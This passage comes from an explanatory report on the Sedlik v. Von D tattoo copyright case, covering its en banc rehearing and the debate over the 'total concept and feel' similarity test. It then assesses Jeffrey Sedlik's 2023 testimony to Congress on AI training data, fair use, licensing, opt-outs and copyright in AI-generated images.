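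The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, gave the most detailed defense of the test in its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026). Its members sue over copying and also get sued for it, and the association supported neither side. It argued that audiences experience a work as a whole, so a purely piece-by-piece comparison can miss what matters. Tushnet (2024) had made a similar point in support of Von D in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, warning that dissecting a work could miss "the forest for the trees."

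The studios also said that a photograph of a face tattooed on an arm was a poor basis for rewriting a rule that covers films, novels and songs. The jury had seen the real tattoo, but the appeals judges had only pictures of it. The studios conceded that the jury may have been wrong and that "concept" is a bad word to give jurors. They proposed asking about total "artistic effect" or "artistic impression" instead. They also pointed out that New York's federal appeals court, whose approach Sedlik had praised, looks at "total concept and feel" too.

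The studios cite the *Pufnstuf* case as an example of the intrinsic test working well, because jurors saw a likeness that a list of details would have missed. But the extrinsic test was much narrower then. Today a plaintiff must pass an extrinsic test that already covers the arrangement of the whole, and then the intrinsic test. A copyright owner who passes the extrinsic test can still lose on the intrinsic test, but one who fails the extrinsic test can't win on the intrinsic test. Changing "concept and feel" to "artistic effect" would fix the conflict with the statute but not that imbalance, unless the court also allowed more review of verdicts.

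Disliking the test's wording doesn't settle which side should win. Johnstone relied heavily on the law professor Bruce Boyden, who has written that nearly all copyright scholars think "total concept and feel" is a horrible test. But Boyden and his colleague Zahr Said filed a brief supporting neither party, and another group of copyright scholars supported Von D, according to the IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026). Goldman, an expert quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*, doubted that any line between substantial and insubstantial similarity would please everyone.

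### Eleven judges rehear the case

Sedlik petitioned on February 17, 2026 for an en banc rehearing, in which a larger group of the court's judges hears the case again. Normally, only such a group can discard a test that earlier panels have followed. The Ninth Circuit granted the rehearing on June 9 and vacated the panel's opinion in a short order that gave no reasons (Bilyk, 2026, *Kat Von D can't erase copyright suit*). Sedlik's law firm, Glaser Weil, said the court hadn't agreed to rehear a copyright case en banc in seven years (*Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*). The order didn't overturn the jury's verdict.

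In his petition, Sedlik asked for a single, objective test. Patry said on the podcast that the test would be whether two works, each taken as a whole, are similar in protected expression. Judges would first decide which elements copyright protects, and jurors would then decide whether the defendant had taken a material amount of them. For the portrait, a judge might tell jurors to ignore Davis's features and the gesture itself, and to compare Sedlik's combination of finger positions, lighting, expression and angle.

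Patry conceded that new wording wouldn't be enough. He wanted the court to consider jury instructions, more detailed verdict forms and a way to review mistaken refusals of summary judgment. A verdict form that recorded the jury's answers separately would have resolved much of the uncertainty in Sedlik's case. Under Patry's proposal, parties could still dispute how much copying is material.

The eleven judges heard the case in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Sedlik's side urged them to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. Wardlaw is one of the eleven, but Johnstone and Mendoza are not. In 2020, an en banc panel of the same court reaffirmed the two-part test in a case about Led Zeppelin.

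The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated November 1, lists no decision. It notes that an en banc court takes over the entire case, whatever issue led the judges to rehear it. The judges could therefore change the similarity test and order a new trial, which Patry had suggested to the original panel, or change it and still uphold the verdict. A new test wouldn't undo the fair use finding on the Process Images, because Von D has already conceded that those pictures are substantially similar.

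## What did Sedlik tell Congress about generative AI, and how well do his arguments hold up?

On May 17, 2023, eight months before the tattoo trial, Sedlik testified to the House subcommittee that handles copyright at a hearing on generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or music on request. Two of the other four witnesses defended training AI on copyrighted works without permission: Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, and Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. The composer Ashley Irwin and the songwriter Dan Navarro sided with Sedlik.

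Sedlik signed his written testimony on behalf of his studio, PLUS and American Photographic Artists. He had also just joined the board of the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' lobby (Copyright Alliance, 2022). Damle said he was speaking only for himself, but Law360's *The Latham Atty Reportedly Behind AI Letter To Congress* later reported that he was on the legal team representing OpenAI in a proposed class action.

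### Copying pictures to train a model

Sedlik's main argument concerns what he calls AI ingestion, the copying of works into the data that an AI system learns from. A developer first collects pictures and their captions, mostly with programs that crawl the web. *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright* (Callison-Burch, 2023) explains that the software then adds visual noise to the pictures and the model tries to remove it. Each mistake leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside the model. The finished model may never produce anything resembling a particular photograph, but Sedlik argues that the developer still copied it. The right to reproduce a work is a separate right, so a lack of substantial similarity in the output doesn't excuse the copying.

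Sedlik was right about that, and Damle didn't dispute it, though they disagreed about the fair use defense. In the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Damle agrees that training a model on Taylor Swift's songs means downloading them, and says that photocopying library books would infringe copyright without a fair use defense.

Sedlik contradicted himself on fair use. He criticized AI developers for making blanket claims of fair use, then made an equally sweeping claim that ingestion is "copyright infringement on a massive scale." He later told Representative Zoe Lofgren that copying a work into a system infringes "unless, fact-specifically, it's fair use," which is a better statement of the law.

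Callison-Burch compared a model to a teenager who learns to sing from Taylor Swift's records and infringes only if her own album copies them. Sag (2023), a law professor who testified to the Senate that July, argued that training is usually fair use because it is "non-expressive". On this view, a developer copies works to extract patterns and facts, without showing anyone the original expression. The main precedent is the *Google Books* case, in which a court let Google scan whole books for a searchable index that displayed only snippets.

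Sedlik answered that his photograph is his own depiction of a fact, and that developers want professional pictures for their expressive value. This is a good answer for image generators, because they use what they have learned about light and composition to make more pictures, whereas Google's index helped people find books.

A model can also memorize a picture and reproduce it. Callison-Burch called this rare, citing a review in which 0.03% of a sample of images were at risk. But he also said language models tend to memorize items that appear many times in their training data. If image models do the same, a famous portrait posted on hundreds of sites is at more risk than an average snapshot.

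By November 2025 there were more than 50 US lawsuits over AI and copyright, according to Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). Two rulings in June 2025 went against Sedlik's broader claim. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He didn't excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the plaintiffs hadn't proved harm to the market for their books. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

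Neither case involved photographs or an image generator, and neither settled how to treat pictures taken from public web pages rather than bought or downloaded from a pirate library. In a pre-publication report in May 2025, the Copyright Office came close to what Sedlik told Lofgren. It concluded that assembling a training set involves the reproduction right, that some training will be fair use and some won't, and that calling training "non-expressive" is a mistake.

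### "Thousands" of copies

Sedlik's evidence that developers had used his work was thin. He said he had found "thousands" of unlicensed copies of his photographs in open databases used for image generation, and that his peers reported the same. He didn't name the databases, give an exact count or explain how he had searched.

The claim is plausible, since Sedlik wrote that he owns hundreds of thousands of photographs, and one public dataset, LAION-400M, has 400 million images. Anyone could search that dataset through a web page, and a site called Have I Been Trained? let artists look for their work in such collections, so Sedlik could have published a list of the photographs he found. Without one, readers can't tell whether he found thousands of different photographs or many copies of a few famous ones.

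"Unlicensed" is also ambiguous. If a magazine had paid to show the Miles Davis portrait on its website, that copy would be licensed. If a crawler then took the portrait from the site, the copy in the database would be unlicensed only if training requires a license, which the two sides disputed.

Developers' private databases are harder to check, and Callison-Burch noted that OpenAI had stopped disclosing its training data. In earlier Senate testimony about websites' liability for user uploads, Sedlik proposed that sites let copyright owners search the uploads by image recognition and metadata. A similar rule for training sets would give photographers the evidence he lacked.

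### The market for training licenses

Sedlik's second argument was that unlicensed training takes away sales. He has sold an artist reference license to a painter, and he said that AI ingestion "falls squarely" into that category.

The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because a painter with a reference license works from one photograph, while training a model draws a little from each of millions. It works better for another practice he mentioned, in which a user uploads someone's photograph to an image generator and asks for a new version. Like the painter, that user has chosen a particular picture to work from.

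Companies were already selling licenses specifically for AI training, so Sedlik didn't need the comparison. The stock agency Shutterstock had supplied OpenAI with pictures to train its image generator, DALL-E. Sedlik told the subcommittee that he had offered his own work for training "for years," but he didn't say whether anyone had bought it or at what price. DMLA, the trade group for stock agencies, also asked in comments to the Copyright Office that developers obtain their training content lawfully and keep records of it.

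A licensing market exists, but judges disagree about whether lost sales in it count against fair use. Alsup and Chhabria both said they don't, because an owner could then claim a lost fee in every case. The same objection weakens Sedlik's 2018 expert report. Judge Stephanos Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a February 2025 ruling about a legal search tool. Ross appealed. The Copyright Office would count lost license fees where a training market exists or is likely to develop, and stock photography is one of the clearest examples.

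Sedlik put less emphasis on the harm from competition. His opening statement complained that AI forces photographers to compete with "machine-made derivatives" of their own work, but he later said that most photographers were bothered by the use of their work without consent or payment, not by AI making pictures more easily than they can. He may have described his colleagues' views fairly, but he played down what Chhabria later considered the most promising argument against AI developers, that a model can flood the market with competing works. Irwin had made this argument at the hearing, warning that AI music would dilute the market for composers.

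Alsup rejected the dilution argument, so it might not have succeeded. It would also require evidence that AI has reduced sales. Sedlik's rough estimate of photographers' incomes isn't such evidence, because even an accurate figure wouldn't show that AI is why they earn little.

### Who would pay photographers, and how much?

Sedlik wanted Congress to require developers to get permission in advance and to pay, either directly or through collective licensing. In collective licensing, one organization licenses many owners' works and distributes the fees among them. Damle objected that training takes billions of works, far more than any American licensing scheme has covered. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, has argued that negotiating so many individual licenses would be prohibitively expensive.

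Callison-Burch objected that the payments would be tiny. Music services pay according to how often people play each song, but nobody can tell how much one picture contributed to what a model produces. He said that dividing the money by volume instead would leave everyone with "a check for two cents."

He was talking about text, and image datasets contain fewer works. The size of the payment also depends on the price. At a hypothetical two cents each, the 400 million pictures in LAION-400M would cost a developer $8 million, and a photographer with 3,000 of them would receive $60. At a hypothetical dollar each, the developer would pay $400 million and the photographer would receive $3,000, a useful sum for someone earning $30,000 a year. Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing, suggested that if nobody could trace the money to individuals, it might go to the copyright industry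 as a whole. That would avoid the tracing problem but might leave photographers with nothing.

Damle also warned that a collective licensing regime would eliminate fair use for training. Jon Baumgarten, another former general counsel of the Copyright Office, disagreed. Baumgarten (2023) pointed to photocopying, where publishers' court victories had led to voluntary collective licenses. He had represented publishers in those cases. Under a voluntary system, a developer can still decline the license and argue fair use in court. But Sedlik said that developers "must be required" to get permission. If Congress enacted that requirement without an exception, it would end the case-by-case fair use inquiry that he had accused developers of ignoring.

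He named one organization that could handle the payments, the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing (ASCRL), without mentioning his ties to it. ArtCenter's undated profile lists him as an ASCRL director, though he may not have been one in May 2023. But he had listed ASCRL among the groups he spoke for in his earlier Senate testimony, and American Photographic Artists (2023) said a month before the House hearing that it had helped create ASCRL. He should have told the subcommittee about these connections whether or not he was a director at the time.

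To license AI training, ASCRL would also have had to abandon its policy of avoiding purely voluntary collective licensing and get new authority from its members. According to American Photographic Artists' *What Photographers Should Know About ASCRL* (2019), it was "not a licensing agency" and passed on money collected under foreign laws, such as levies on photocopiers and digital storage. It avoided voluntary collective licensing because this might compete with its members' own sales.

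ASCRL's payment formula would be easier to adapt to AI. It gives photographers points for how many works they have published and how often, so it can divide a pool of money without knowing who copied what. But it might pay a photographer for pictures that no developer had used, and pay nothing to someone whose unpublished web portfolio was in the training set.

Another limit is that a voluntary organization can license only its members' work. Venitsanopoulos says in *Member spotlight* that ASCRL represents over 16,000 illustrators and photographers, but a web crawler also collects pictures from millions of people who have never heard of ASCRL. A developer would have to leave out nonmembers' pictures, make separate deals or rely on fair use.

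Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) presents voluntary collective licensing as a practical solution, though the center sells such licenses. Serena Dederding, who works for a British licensing body, told the UK Parliament that direct deals were usually between large AI developers and large publishers or media companies. An independent photographer is unlikely to get such a deal alone, which is the best reason for a collective. The Copyright Office is more cautious than Sedlik and has recommended letting the licensing market develop before the government steps in.

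### Opt-outs and missing metadata

Callison-Burch preferred an opt-out, which would let developers use any picture unless its owner objected. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with opt-in, where a service must get permission first, and gives YouTube and Spotify as examples of the two approaches. Sedlik said that AI training "can't be an opt-out and shouldn't require an opt-in," because copyright protects a work automatically.

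Yet he had opened his testimony by announcing PLUS's work on its AI permission field. A field that can be set to "prohibited" looks much like an opt-out. PLUS avoids an outright contradiction by saying that an empty field gives no permission, so the field notifies developers of a right the photographer already has. But if developers take every unmarked picture, the field becomes an opt-out in practice, because photographers have to fill it in to have any hope of keeping their work out.

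The European Union has an opt-out system. A 2019 directive allows commercial data mining of works that a company can lawfully access, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, so a PLUS prohibition can have legal effect there. In the United States, the Copyright Office agreed with Sedlik in its 2025 report that making owners opt out conflicts with the principle of consent.

Opting out also comes too late for pictures a model has already been trained on. According to a California State Assembly policy paper, there appears to be no practical way to remove particular works from a trained model. But Sedlik told the subcommittee that some AI companies were starting to adapt their systems to respect artists' rights, "or at least they are saying" so.

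Sedlik also complained that social media platforms strip out the metadata that carries such declarations. The same California paper describes developers removing attribution from scraped content before training. Sedlik asked Congress to widen Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of rights metadata. He told the subcommittee that removal is illegal only if someone does it intentionally, to aid or hide infringement. This slightly overstates what photographers must prove. In a civil suit, the owner must show that the removal was intentional, but need only show that the remover had reasonable grounds to know it would aid or hide an infringement.

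Even so, that link to infringement can defeat a claim against an AI developer. In *Kadrey*, the authors also accused Meta of removing copyright information from their books. Chhabria rejected the claim because he had found the training to be fair use, so there was no infringement for the removal to conceal. Sedlik's amendment would remove that link, so a developer could win on fair use and still be liable for deleting a photographer's name.

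This may be his most practical proposal, since it doesn't require Congress to decide whether training is fair use. It would need careful drafting, because some websites delete metadata to keep strangers from learning where users took their photographs. A law could require sites to keep the owner's name and license terms but let them delete the location.

Sedlik also recommended C2PA, a standard for recording an image's origin and edits, as a way to identify altered news photographs. That record is usually embedded in the file too, so stripping the metadata can remove it. The PLUS Coalition says it has since adopted the ISCC, an identifier for digital content, alongside image recognition and signals hidden in the picture itself, so that it doesn't depend on embedded data alone. These could help reconnect a stripped file with its owner, but a developer would still have to check.

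### Copyright in generated images

Finally, Sedlik argued that a picture made only by typing prompts should have no copyright, but that any human expression an artist adds to it should be protected. He was responding to the suggestion that writing a prompt is like using a camera. He said photographers choose the light, viewpoint, framing and moment, and that someone who instructs a machine doesn't exercise that control.

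Damle agreed that a simple prompt isn't enough, but expected most cases to involve a person revising the machine's output over many rounds. He compared this to a photographer adjusting a camera's settings. Callison-Burch called the Copyright Office's guidance "ill-advised", arguing that people who work with AI deserve copyright in the result. Sedlik's own profession once faced similar doubts about whether a photograph could have an author. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light.

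This argument has held up best. In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output. The Office said copyright can still protect creative changes a person makes afterward and any original human work that remains visible in the result. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The applicant in that case had listed a machine as the only author.

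The Copyright Office's reasoning depends on how much control the tools allow, so better tools could change its conclusion. A user who could set the position of each finger, the height of the lens and the lighting would be making many of the choices that Sedlik made for the Miles Davis portrait.
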